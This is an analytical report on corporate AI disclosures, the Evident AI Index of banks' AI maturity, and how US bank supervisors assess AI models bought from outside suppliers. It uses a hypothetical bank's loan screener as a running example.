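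An earlier count, The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, covered filings up to August 2025 and put the share at 72%. The number of financial companies naming AI as a risk rose from 14 to 63 in two years, and the number in health care rose from 5 to 47. Damage to reputation was the most common concern, mentioned by 38% of all companies. Forty-two companies cited mistakes by AI that deals with customers, and 18 cited security weaknesses from relying on cloud hosts and other suppliers. All of these are risks to the company and its shareholders, so a wrongly refused loan applicant matters in such a filing only if the refusal could lead to a lawsuit or bad publicity.

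Few S&P 500 directors have disclosed expertise in AI. Their share rose from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025, while the share with expertise in technology generally rose from 20% to 51%. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO cite a higher figure, 13%, but that is the share of companies with at least one director who has AI expertise.

Counts of board oversight vary much more. Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser that tells investors how it recommends voting at shareholder meetings, reviewed the 2025 meeting documents of the S&P 100, a group of the largest US companies. According to Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, the review found that 54% disclosed board oversight of AI, 45% had an AI policy, and 28% had both. ISS, another proxy adviser, looked at 3,048 US companies of all sizes for *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) and found board oversight at 245 of them, or 8%.

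Company size probably explains most of that difference, but it can't fully explain the AI Company Data Initiative's figure of 40%. The wording of the initiative's question may also have raised the figure. The initiative asks whether the company has designated a board, a committee, one or more people, or a similar body to review ethical issues, so a company with a single responsible manager might be able to answer yes.

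Citigroup, a large bank, is one of the companies that Wenger examines closely. A board committee reviews trends in AI and oversees management's approach to generative AI, which produces text or images. Directors receive training on AI, though the bank identifies none as an expert. In its Form 10-K, the bank warns that AI could help fraudsters get around identity checks. Investors can learn from these disclosures who would receive a report if something went wrong, but customers can't learn which decisions Citigroup leaves to software or how to challenge one.

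### How investors use the information

In a Glass Lewis survey of US investors, 65% said that every company should clearly disclose how its board oversees AI, and 67% said they judge AI issues case by case. In a survey by the accounting firm PwC, cited by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 42% of investors wanted more openness about companies' AI investments, and the same share wanted clearer figures on returns and savings.

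The foundation and UNESCO recommend that investors use their questions as a checklist before buying shares and as an agenda for meetings afterwards. They also suggest allowing for weak governance when valuing a company. ESG-AM, a small Swiss asset manager, asked four companies to take part in the initiative's survey. A telecommunications company took part after a call with its AI and investor relations teams. A chip company said it lacked the resources but might join later, a large technology company replied that it already disclosed plenty, and a consumer electronics company never answered.

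Shareholders can go further and put a proposal to a vote, usually asking the company to report on its AI. At US companies, 15 such proposals in the 2024 and 2025 voting seasons won about 30% support on average, according to a study that the foundation and UNESCO cite. That is nearly double the average for other environmental and social proposals. European investors backed the AI proposals more often than American investors did. Wenger notes that several AI proposals at Meta did well among outside shareholders, but the vote totals masked this support because the company has a class of shares with extra votes.

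Most of the 15 proposals went to large technology companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta or to a few media companies. Shareholder votes on AI have so far been concentrated at many of the companies that outside raters already watch. Shareholder proposals could be useful at a bank, where shareholders might ask for a report on how often loan officers overturn the screener's decisions.

Microsoft hired the law firm Foley Hoag to carry out an independent assessment after some shareholders raised concerns that government agencies were using its products to violate human rights, particularly those of Black and Indigenous people. In response to these shareholders, Microsoft also published the assessment's scope, methods and findings. The World Benchmarking Alliance considers this the only assessment that comes close to its current standard. The assessment is also unusual because it examines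 how customers use the supplier's technology.

### What a published policy proves

For most of the questions in these datasets, most companies publish no answer, and readers easily assume that those companies do nothing. The AI Company Data Initiative found that 72% of its companies reported no impact assessment. A Thomson Reuters article about the results makes the much stronger claim that these companies "conduct no AI impact assessments". The foundation and UNESCO recorded unclear cases as "insufficient information" and warn that a lack of disclosure doesn't confirm inaction. A bank might assess every system it buys and keep the results confidential because they describe its own weaknesses and perhaps its supplier's.

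Stricter criteria can make it look as if companies have abandoned a practice. The World Benchmarking Alliance counted 16 technology companies that conducted human rights impact assessments in 2024. When it next assessed companies, it found none that had conducted a comprehensive one. The alliance had raised its standard in between, so the fall to zero isn't evidence that any company stopped conducting them.

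A company may also have little to publish because it is cautious about using AI. Nintendo has no standalone AI policy and did poorly on disclosure, but it says it avoids building new generative AI tools into its games and creative work. A benchmark that rewards AI policies will rank it below a company that uses such tools widely and publishes a set of AI principles.

Conversely, a yes does not prove that a company uses AI carefully. Within a week, the example bank could write a set of principles, add AI to a board committee's duties and name a framework. It would then score well on several of the questions above, but it could still refuse every applicant who scores below 40 without anyone opening the file. Even the question on human oversight, which comes closest to this problem, covers only whether a policy exists. A bank with a policy would satisfy it whether its loan officers had two minutes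 per file or twenty.

Some of the commitments are also less voluntary than they look. Of the companies that named a governance framework, 53% named the EU AI Act, a law that the companies it covers must obey whether they mention it or not. The rapid spread of risk warnings in US filings also calls for caution. Part of the rise surely reflects wider use of AI, but companies can easily copy a warning from a competitor, and it gives them some protection if shareholders later sue.

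The evidence linking disclosure to better results is thin and mostly concerns business success. The foundation and UNESCO cite Thomson Reuters research in which organisations with visible AI strategies were twice as likely to see revenue grow because of AI. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether hospital patients or loan applicants are safer with such organisations.

Companies that make false statements about AI face legal risk, at least when the statements mislead investors. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices company disclosures, announced settlements totalling $400,000 with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI. The SEC expects statements about AI to be specific to the company, verifiable and free of hype, according to JD Supra's *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026). Such enforcement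 works best against precise claims, such as a bank's claim that its screener has no bias. A bank's claim that it takes fairness seriously is almost impossible to contradict, so the threat of a penalty might push cautious companies towards vaguer language.

Supporters of disclosure can accept most of these objections and still defend it, because a published commitment gives outsiders something to check later. Stelling and colleagues could point out that xAI had released a model without the usual test results, but only because xAI had promised in writing to share them. ESG-AM also reports that companies that repeatedly took part in an older survey about their workforces tended to give more detailed and consistent answers over time. On this view, the first year's yes-or-no answers matter mainly because investors can use them to ask further questions the next year.

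This scoring works better when companies disclose specific practices. Some of the most useful details about deployers in the World Benchmarking Alliance's work come from its case studies. Spark, a telecommunications company in New Zealand, requires employees who want to buy AI from a vendor to submit an assessment of the vendor's security, privacy and safety. Telstra, an Australian telecommunications company, waited to use Microsoft's Copilot until the underlying model ran in Telstra's region, and it keeps certain customer data out of the assistant. An investor could ask Spark how many vendors failed the assessment, or ask Telstra who checks that the data stays out.

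The example bank could be just as specific by publishing a rule that a loan officer reads every application scoring below 40. Unlike a promise to use AI responsibly, this rule would let a refused applicant ask what the officer had concluded and let a regulator check the bank's records against it.

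## Ranking banks on their use of AI

Outsiders compare banks by name more often than other deployers of AI. The main comparison is the Evident AI Index, published by Evident, a London company that sells research on AI to financial firms. Alexandra Mousavizadeh, an economist who had built a ranking of countries' progress in AI, co-founded the company and launched the index in January 2023, according to Fortune (2023). The first edition covered 23 banks in North America and Europe, and the fifth, from October 2026, covers 50 of the world's largest.

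Evident ranks banks on "AI maturity", which roughly means how far a bank has adopted AI and how well equipped it is to adopt more.

### What Evident counts

Evident uses only public information. Mousavizadeh doesn't trust surveys, because the answers vary with who fills them in and that person's mood, she said in American Banker's *JPMorgan Chase, RBC, Citi score high on Evident's AI maturity index*. Her company instead looks at job postings, patents, conference papers, shared software code, investments in AI companies and letters to regulators. It assesses each bank on more than 70 indicators, in four groups that it calls pillars:

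- Talent (45% of the score): how many employees work on AI, what share of the workforce they make up, and how the bank recruits and trains them.
- Innovation (30%): research papers, patents, open-source software and investments in AI companies.
- Leadership (15%): what executives say about AI in public, and whether the bank discloses its uses of AI and their results.
- Transparency (10%): the bank's visible activity on "responsible AI", the industry's term for work on making AI fair, secure and accountable.

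*Here's the 2025 Evident AI Index* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2025) gives these weights for 2025, and Evident (2026) kept them for 2026. Talent counted for slightly less in 2023, at 40% of the score, and Evident measured it from the LinkedIn pages of 120,000 bank employees who held any of 39 job titles, according to *AI & Banking Progress Report*. A bank could raise its count a little under this method by giving some of its analysts new titles.

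### The October 2026 results

| Bank | Overall | Talent | Innovation | Leadership | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorganChase | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Capital One | 2 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 18 |
| Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) | 3 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| CommBank | 4 | 3 | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| Wells Fargo | 5 | 6 | 6 | 29 | 7 |
| UBS | 6 | 4 | 17 | 9 | 4 |
| Bank of America | 7 | 7 | 8 | 17 | 13 |
| Citigroup | 8 | 5 | 3 | 42 | 19 |
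| Morgan Stanley | 9 | 16 | 4 | 13 | 8 |
| TD Bank | 10 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 5 |

The top three were the same as in 2025. Euronews' *UBS only European bank in top 10 of AI adoption* (2026) reports that JPMorganChase widened its lead, but the table on Evident's website gives only ranks, so readers can't see by how much.

Capital One came second overall, although 39 banks did better on Leadership and 17 did better on Transparency. The top five on Transparency were, in order, JPMorganChase, CommBank, RBC, UBS and TD Bank. Seven of the overall top ten were also in the top ten for Transparency, but the two rankings were less alike further down. Scotiabank came 12th on Transparency and 30th overall, and Spain's CaixaBank came 16th and 40th.

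Banks' positions in the Transparency ranking also change quickly. In one year, CaixaBank rose 24 places and the Australian bank ANZ fell 21 places to last. Large banks seldom change how they treat customers that fast, so the moves more likely reflect what the banks published, or scores so close together that a few points can move a bank many places.

### What counts as transparency

Evident defines this pillar as how far banks reinforce responsible-AI principles through staff, research, partnerships and communication. In 2025, UBS and Lloyds tied for the top mark in one part of the pillar because they shared the most about the guardrails around their AI systems, according to Mousavizadeh and Ayles.

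None of the published headings covers errors, complaints, penalties or harm to customers. If the example bank's loan screener wrongly refused 300 people, the bank would lose no points under those headings. Evident does count employees who work on model risk, which means testing the bank's models for faults. These employees may be the most relevant ones for a loan applicant, but Evident puts them under Talent with the people who build the systems.

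Banks publish more about responsible AI than they used to. In 2023 Evident found that 8 of the 23 banks it then covered had no public responsible-AI principles. The FF News headline, *No Evidence of Responsible AI Activity*, overstated that finding, since Mousavizadeh said in the same article that many banks were running internal programmes and withholding the details. Only JPMorganChase, RBC and TD Bank showed a clear strategic focus on responsible AI, and all three were still in the top five for Transparency in 2026.

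By 2025, 42 of the 50 banks had a senior person in charge of responsible AI, up from 33 a year earlier, and the number of people working on it had more than doubled. Finance Connect adds that 35 banks belonged to partnerships on AI governance and that the banks' research papers on responsible AI had increased by 60% in a year. The 2023 figure comes from a smaller group of banks and a different question, so the numbers don't show exactly how much has changed.

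### How far hiring can take a bank

Transparency is worth only 10 of the 100 points, so a bank with no marks on it and full marks on the other three pillars would score 90 (45 + 30 + 15). For comparison, the top insurer in Evident's separate 2025 ranking of insurers scored 63 and the average was 35.5, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Winning With AI*.

Suppose the example bank earns 40% of the available marks on every pillar, for a total of 40. It then recruits AI specialists until its Talent mark reaches 80%. This adds 18 points (45% of 40), so the bank now scores 58 without changing its loan screener. If it also closed its responsible-AI programme and lost every Transparency mark, it would drop by only 4 points, to 54. If it had instead kept its original staff and raised Transparency from 40% to 100%, it would have gained 6 points on its original score, for a total of 46.

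Hiring AI staff can be a slow way for a bank to raise its Talent score. Training and career development also count towards the score, and Evident doesn't publish the weights within the pillar. It also measures AI staff as a share of all employees, so a very large bank has to hire many people to improve. A bank can also add AI staff by buying a company that already employs them. Capital One's AI team grew by 73% in the year to October 2025, largely because it bought the card company Discover, and the bank took first place on Talent. Mousavizadeh and Ayles report that Capital One and JPMorganChase raised their overall scores by more than any other bank in the top ten. Some of Capital One's gain probably came from its patents and research.

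The insurer USAA is an even clearer case. In 2025 it ranked third of 30 overall and first on Talent, despite being near the bottom on Leadership and Transparency, according to Invezz's *Is insurance AI just a cost-cutter?* (2025). In 2026 it rose eight places on Transparency, to 13th, but slipped to fourth on Talent and fell to eighth overall in Evident's table.

### Regional editions

Evident has also ranked 25 banks in the Middle East and Africa (June 2026) and 20 in Latin America (July 2026). In both regions Innovation counts for 25% and Leadership for 20%, while Talent stays at 45% and Transparency at 10%.

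Emirates NBD, from Dubai, came first in Evident's Middle East and Africa edition but 14th on the Transparency pillar, where First Abu Dhabi Bank ranked first, followed by four South African banks. The National reported that Emirates NBD had topped "an index tracking the use of responsible artificial intelligence". Readers could easily take that as a judgement on how safely the bank uses AI, but nine-tenths of the score is based on other things.

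In Latin America, Evident ranked the digital bank Nubank first overall and Itaú Unibanco first on Transparency. Sixteen of the 20 banks mention responsible AI in their strategy documents, but only nine have published formal principles, according to Evident's summary of the results.

Banks that buy their AI will usually score lower on Talent than banks that build their own systems. Evident's *2026 Key Findings Report* (2026) found that banks in the Middle East and Africa tend to buy products and integrate them, and that relative to their total staff, they have on average half as many AI developers as the banks in the global index. The customers of a bank that buys its AI depend mostly on how carefully the bank chooses and tests those products, but the index's published headings barely cover this, apart from the count of model-risk staff.

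### Criticism of the index, and Evident's replies

In 2023 Aaron McPherson, a consultant at AFM Consulting, told American Banker that the index was useful but that public data "can be gamed". A bank with a good marketing team can mention AI in all its communications and seem to be doing more than it is. McPherson added that banks "hire loudly and fire quietly", so outsiders may not notice when a project fails and the specialists leave. Mousavizadeh argued that many separate data points are more accurate than a bank's own answers and reveal a lot about what happens inside it. Using many data points is a reasonable safeguard against one exaggerated press release, but a weaker one against a bank that exaggerates consistently.

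McPherson also wanted Evident to count working AI products. Evident now does this in part, since its Leadership pillar covers disclosed uses of AI and their outcomes. Mousavizadeh said at the time that seven banks had volunteered to submit more sensitive data. Evident now also sells a private benchmark of AI deployment, spending and returns. It may well be more accurate than the public index, but it is a service for the firms themselves.

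Evident acknowledges in *Talent depth and research focus reveal which banks are building scalable AI* (2026) that published papers, one of its measures, may become a less complete sign of maturity as banks become more advanced and some of their research moves out of public view.

Another objection is that a high rank has no visible connection with efficiency. The Stack's *These banks are best at AI says a closely watched annual index* quotes a statement that AI maturity is "not (yet)" showing up in measures such as the cost-to-income ratio, which compares a bank's running costs with its income. The software vendor Teradata says that Evident's 2024 report did find a strong link, because 60% of the banks that lowered their cost-to-income ratio had kept or improved their rank. This is weak evidence, since 32 of all 50 banks (64%) kept or improved their rank in the 2026 table, so 60% may be no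 more than one would expect of any group of banks. Even a strong link with efficiency would be little evidence of safety, because a bank can also cut costs by rejecting low-scoring applicants without anyone reading their applications.

Evident also does business with the industry it ranks. It sells benchmarking, research and membership to financial institutions, according to its website, and runs events for their executives. The banks use their ranks as publicity. RBC (2026) announced its third place in a press release that included praise from Mousavizadeh. Mousavizadeh has also suggested that banks use the index to attract talent, the pillar with the most weight, so a good rank may help a bank keep its position.

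Evident sells to banks, but it describes its index as independent and based exclusively on public information. The business relationship isn't evidence that paying clients rank higher, and using public data makes favouritism harder to hide. However, outsiders can't recalculate a bank's rank from a table without scores or indicator weights. The relationship is more likely to affect what Evident chooses to measure, since it has little commercial reason to start counting banks' wrongful refusals.

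### Rankings of other deployers

Evident uses the same four pillars to rank other financial companies. Allianz, AXA and Manulife lead its 2026 ranking of 30 insurers, which uses the same weights as the global bank index. Allianz and AXA also rank first and second on Transparency, followed by Zurich and Manulife. The number of insurers' partnerships on responsible AI doubled in a year, and 20 of the 30 insurers now report at least one use of AI with a measured outcome, up from 12, according to Evident's *2026 Key Findings Report* (2026) on insurance.

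In November 2026 Evident published its first ranking of asset managers, covering 30 firms, with BlackRock, Vanguard and Fidelity at the top. Franklin Templeton came eighth overall despite ranking 27th on Transparency. Evident also covers payments companies, but it does not rank companies outside finance, such as energy companies and utilities.

*Banking on trust* (2026), by the consulting firm Deloitte, asked banks much more directly about their controls. It surveyed 135 senior leaders at large banks and scored their answers on 41 indicators of AI governance. Only 13% of the banks reached the highest of four levels. At 72% of the banks, the central register listed fewer than half of the bank's uses of AI, and only 44% monitored the risks of AI agents from development to use.

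These answers are closer to what a loan applicant needs to know, because a bank can hardly check a screening tool that is missing from its own register. But the banks are reporting on themselves, which is the weakness Mousavizadeh sees in surveys. Deloitte also doesn't name the banks, so an applicant can't find out whether JPMorganChase, which ranks first for AI maturity, is among the 72%.

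## How bank supervisors assess AI bought from outside suppliers

Bank supervisors can learn much that rankings and surveys leave out, and they can tell a bank what to fix. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share supervision of most others. State agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

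Bank supervisors paid close attention to banks' AI in 2026, mostly in private. In June, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks hard questions about it, according to *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026). The sources asked not to be named because the talks were private, the OCC didn't respond to a request for comment, and the Federal Reserve declined to comment, The Daily Record (2026) reported. In October, six more unnamed people described growing efforts to contain AI risks, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

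### How a bank checks a model it built

Examiners mostly assess how well a bank tests, approves and monitors the models it relies on, a process known as model risk management. The OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on this process in 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with new guidance, which appears in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) and accompanies the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (Bulletin 2026-13).

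The procedures are easiest to follow for a model the bank built itself, such as a formula that estimates an applicant's chance of default from income, debts and payment history. The bank lists the formula in an inventory of the models it is using or developing, with enough information for a reader to understand the risks.

The bank then decides how much scrutiny the model needs. Under the guidance, this depends largely on the model's purpose and how much of the bank's business relies on its output. Banks often express the result as a risk tier. A model that scores 10,000 loan applications a year would belong in a high tier, while one that predicts how much cash a branch needs would belong in a low tier, where the bank might only monitor it.

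Validation is the main test, and people who didn't build the model should normally do it. They need the expertise to find faults, and enough independence and standing in the bank to get them fixed. They review the model's design, assumptions and data, and compare its estimates with what happened. If the model gave 1,000 past borrowers each a 3% chance of default, about 30 of them should have defaulted. If 60 did, the bank probably needs to adjust or rebuild the model. Validation generally comes before first use, but the agencies allow a bank with an urgent need to start earlier if it adds controls, such as limits on how it uses the model.

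The bank repeats the comparison for as long as it uses the model, because its customers and the economy change. If the estimates drift, the bank can apply a correction to the model's output, called an overlay, while it works on a repair. Before it eventually retires the model, it should check that no other system relies on it. It should also keep the records it would need to explain old decisions. The April guidance doesn't mention retirement, although banks commonly treat it as the last stage.

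### Why a hosted model is harder to check

The bank's reviewers can't see the weights or training data of the hosted model behind the loan screener, so they can't review its design as they would their own formula. They have to rely on the vendor's documents and their own testing.

Testing can still reveal a lot. The reviewers could run 500 old applications through the screener and have loan officers read the same documents. If the screener misreads a figure in one application out of a hundred, they should find about five errors. But if a tenth of the applicants are self-employed, the sample contains only 50 of their files, and the reviewers would expect to find half an error in them on average. To find 50 such errors, they would need about 5,000 files from self-employed applicants. Even then, the bank would need the developer's help to find out why the screener misreads these files.

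The supplier can also change the model after the bank has validated it, perhaps without the bank noticing. The bank can check for changes by rescoring the same old applications every week. If an update lowers the scores of self-employed applicants by five points, 50 files should be enough to reveal it, because the bank compares each one with its own earlier score. The check is inexpensive and doesn't require anyone's permission.

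Open-ended output is harder to assess. A borrower either defaults or doesn't, so the bank can eventually check an estimate against the outcome. The chat assistant's reply to a question about fees could take thousands of acceptable forms, and no later event shows whether the reply was good, so someone has to read and judge a sample. The assistant may also answer the same question differently on two days, so a single test is weak evidence of how it will answer in future.

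The developer also decides when to retire the model. Once it withdraws a version, the bank can't rerun a disputed application on the version that led to the refusal. A careful bank would therefore store what the model extracted from each document and the resulting score.

### What the April 2026 guidance leaves out

The agencies acknowledge that the vendor of a purchased model may withhold its code, data or methods, but write that the principles of model risk management "remain applicable". The bank, or an outside firm it hires, should validate the product. The bank should also understand the product's design, development data and performance, monitor the results, and document any changes it makes to suit its own business. The agencies don't explain how a bank can understand development data it can't see. They suggest, for models in general, that comparing a model with another may be more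 practical than studying the theory behind it.

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI and AI agents from the guidance because these are "novel and rapidly evolving." The guidance still covers other AI. The agencies add that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover.

The guidance therefore covers the bank's in-house default formula but not its chat assistant. The loan screener is harder to classify. The model that reads the payslips is generative, but the vendor's method of turning that reading into a score may well be an ordinary statistical one. A bank that followed the guidance literally could validate the scoring without checking the payslip reading, which is where the misread figures come from. The rule of refusing everyone who scores below 40 probably doesn't count as a model on its own, because the definition excludes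 simple rule-based processes. However, the agencies warn that even a sound model can carry high risk if a bank misuses it, so a thorough reviewer would look at the threshold anyway.

The guidance isn't binding, even for the models it covers. The agencies state that ignoring it will not lead to supervisory criticism, although they may still act if poor model management causes a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", such as financial losses, errors in accounts and poor business decisions. Wrongly refusing an applicant doesn't fit that definition well unless it costs the bank money.

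The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit-scoring models. The guidance was nearly 30 years old, so losing it may make little difference to examiners, but it covered the kind of decision the loan screener makes.

American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers now have to sort out many of the problems of AI, especially agents, by themselves. The agencies have a reasonable defence, since procedures designed for formulas that predict loan defaults don't fit a chat assistant very well, and detailed new ones could go out of date within months. They promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information on banks' use of generative AI and agents. By 2 December 2026, nearly eight months later, the OCC's list of *2026 Bulletins* (2026) contained no title matching that request.

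### New instructions for examiners

In November the OCC (2026) filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners, which applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. The framework has sixteen components, from data governance to internal audit, and covers uses such as credit decisions, customer service and fraud detection. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order from the autumn.

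The OCC says a bank may classify an AI system by the consequences of failure and by how much authority the bank has given it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. The same reasoning would rate a tool that screens loan applications as much riskier than one that summarizes meetings, even if both use the same model.

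Banks don't have to follow this framework either. It sets no enforceable standards or new expectations, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), but it shows banks what examiners may ask. Pape reports that the state agencies' umbrella group published similar material in September, with questions, document lists and risk tiers that state examiners may use.

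### Whether examiners can inspect the supplier

US supervisors can examine the work of a bank's AI suppliers, at least to some extent. In its *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* (2025), the OCC reminded suppliers that it can examine certain services they perform for a bank as if the bank performed them on its own premises. It also listed AI among the essential functions that banks buy from outside.

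This power probably covers the vendor that runs the loan screener. Whether it covers the developer is less clear, since the developer may have no contract with the bank and sells the same model to customers in every industry. Because the power concerns services performed for a bank, examiners would have a decent case for asking how a supplier stores applicants' documents or announces updates, but a weaker one for inspecting how a developer trained a general-purpose model years before the bank bought anything built on it. Examiners will therefore put most of their questions to the bank, which has to get the answers from its suppliers.

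Banks that struggle to get correct bills from their core providers are unlikely to get training records from OpenAI, a more powerful supplier. Core providers run the systems behind a bank's accounts and payments, and the three largest served more than 70% of US deposit-taking institutions in 2022. In a poll that the OCC cites, institutions rated their core providers' effectiveness at 2.78 out of 5. Community banks told the agency that they had restricted access to their own data and that bills were so confusing that staff spent many hours catching repeated errors.

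The American Bankers Association wants regulators to examine more of these suppliers and help develop common standards for vetting them, according to the ABA Banking Journal. The request makes sense, even though banks have an interest in passing on some of the work. If examiners properly inspected one popular screening tool, hundreds of banks could avoid sending its vendor the same questionnaire.

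The agencies are instead giving banks more freedom in how they manage suppliers. Third-party risk management, the checking and monitoring of outside suppliers, has its own guidance from 2023, which also isn't binding. In September 2026 the agencies proposed a less detailed replacement. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that banks would still be liable for what suppliers do in carrying out regulated banking activities. But a bank could accept a supplier that refuses visits or withholds information if the bank decided that other factors made up for this, and examiners would give weight to its "reasonable judgment". Banks could also pool their checks on suppliers.

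One proposed change could affect loan applicants. Under the 2023 guidance, a significant impact on customers is one reason for stricter oversight of a supplier. The proposal would focus on relationships whose disruption could lead to a breach of the law or materially harm the bank's finances. An AI loan screener can harm applicants without any disruption if it runs as usual but misreads one file in a hundred.

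The industry hadn't asked for so much change. In May, trade groups for banks and financial technology companies wrote in the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) that the 2023 guidance was still a strong foundation and needed no large-scale revision. In November the agencies extended the comment period, and the 2023 guidance remains in effect until they finish its replacement.

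### The loan screener under examination

Suppose the example bank is a national bank with $50 billion in assets, and OCC examiners use the November framework to review its loan screener. They would probably start by looking for the screener in the bank's AI inventory. They might not find it, since most large banks in the survey by Deloitte, which sells related advice, had inventories that left out more than half of their uses of AI.

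If the screener is listed, the examiners can ask for the document that defines its purpose. According to Morrison Foerster, this document may set out what the system is and isn't for, which data it can use, and when a person has to step in. Suppose the bank's document describes a tool that "assists loan officers", but the records show that applicants who score below 40 never reach a loan officer. The bank would then be using the tool for something it didn't approve.

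Next, the examiners look at the risk rating. The bank rated the screener as medium risk because the vendor's scoring method is simple. Under the framework, the examiners could argue for a higher rating because being refused a loan is serious for a customer and the screener's refusals are automatic.

The framework distinguishes two kinds of human control. A person "in the loop" reviews and approves an output before the bank acts on it. A person "on the loop" watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The bank has someone in the loop for scores between 40 and 70. It has nobody in the loop for scores below 40, and a manager who receives a monthly total of refusals isn't watching the system in any useful sense.

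The validation report is from March, and the developer has since replaced the model. The bank's monitoring shows a steady average score, but when the examiners ask for the figures by type of applicant, they find that self-employed people have lost five points since the update. The examiners have good grounds for asking, because the OCC allows them to consider rare but harmful events as well as average performance. The file on the vendor consists mainly of the vendor's own assurances, and most firms in the British survey also relied on assurances from their vendors.

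Examiners usually respond to a weakness by issuing a "matter requiring attention", a formal notice that the bank has to correct it. In August the OCC and the FDIC adopted a rule that makes these notices harder to issue. The rule directs examiners towards material financial risks and away from process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*.

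By that standard, examiners might not criticize the loan screener. Suppose it wrongly refuses 30 people a year, each of whom would have earned the bank $500. The bank loses $15,000, a trivial amount for its size. The outdated validation report and the inaccurate purpose document look like paperwork problems, which the rule tells examiners to worry about less.

The examiners could still act if the refusals broke the law. The revised policies cover compliance as well as financial soundness, according to the OCC's statement in Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. The agency may also treat a large bank more strictly than a small one for the same practice. But being self-employed isn't a protected characteristic in US lending law, so the five-point drop wouldn't automatically count as discrimination. The examiners would have to show something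 more, such as that the bank gave refused applicants false reasons.

The case for the August rule is that examiners have limited time and should spend it on problems that could cause a bank to fail. The Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat wants regulators to scrap the rule's limits on examiners because they could obstruct oversight of risks that AI makes worse, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. That objection is mainly about cyberattacks, but it is at least as strong for the loan screener, because 30 wrongful refusals can't threaten a bank's finances the way a serious cyberattack easily can.

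### What the public can see

The applicants would not be told about any of this. The OCC treats examination reports, letters between examiners and banks, and information related to enforcement as non-public, according to Orrick's *OCC proposes to overhaul rules governing disclosure of confidential supervisory information* (2026). A bank can't publish even a good report without the agency's permission.

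Supervisors also give each bank a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5, known as CAMELS, short for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. AI is not rated separately, so poor control of the loan screener would most naturally count against management. Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'* reports that the agencies proposed changes to the system in May 2026, and that the industry has urged them to consider dropping the management rating. If the agencies dropped it, weak AI governance might not affect a bank's rating until it had cost the bank money.

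The Federal Reserve's latest public supervision report counted roughly 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets as well managed, up sharply from 2024 (Campbell, 2026, *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*). The Federal Reserve revised its rating system in between, so the rise doesn't show that the banks became better managed. The figure also covers management as a whole and doesn't identify individual banks. Formal enforcement actions are easier to find because the OCC has a public search page for them, but a bank can have many weaknesses that never lead to one.

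The OCC (2026) defends confidentiality as necessary for the "candid information exchange" on which supervision depends. This is a serious argument, because the bank's staff are more likely to show examiners the drop in self-employed applicants' scores if they don't expect to read about it in a newspaper. Publishing a weakness might also help someone attack the bank's systems, and publishing a low rating could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money from a bank that would otherwise have recovered.

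Publishing a bank's overall rating could frighten depositors, which is a good reason to keep it secret, but few people would withdraw their money over a finding that loan officers should read more files. US supervisors already publish evaluations of named banks under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages banks to serve poorer neighbourhoods, and anyone can search them on the OCC's website. These evaluations are an imperfect precedent because they depend less on staff admitting to faults, but they show that supervisors can assess named banks in public without causing bank runs.

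Secrecy also has drawbacks that the OCC's argument doesn't address. An applicant can't choose a bank that checks its refusals over one that doesn't. A hospital or insurer considering a bank's AI vendor can't learn that examiners found the vendor's product unreliable. Outsiders can't tell whether supervisors are doing a good job, which matters more now that examiners have been told to criticise less.

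The OCC and the FDIC have both proposed looser rules on sharing examiners' confidential findings (Morrison Foerster, *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information*, 2026). Under the OCC's version, a bank could share findings with its affiliates, and with US-based service providers that sign a suitable confidentiality agreement, without asking the agency first. This would help vendors repair faults, because they could read what the examiners wrote. A bank that used a French developer such as Mistral might still need permission to share the same finding. The refused applicants aren't service providers, so they would most likely have to complain to the bank to find out about the misread payslip.

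## Checks on AI in energy companies and hospitals

Energy companies and hospitals also depend on AI built by other companies, and mistakes can cause blackouts or injuries as well as financial losses. As with banks, it matters who checks the company using the AI, what standard they apply and whether the public can see the result.

### What energy companies use AI for

A grid operator has to match electricity supply to demand at every moment, so it needs to forecast how much power people will use. Machine learning improves these forecasts and can give control-room staff recommendations in real time, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid.

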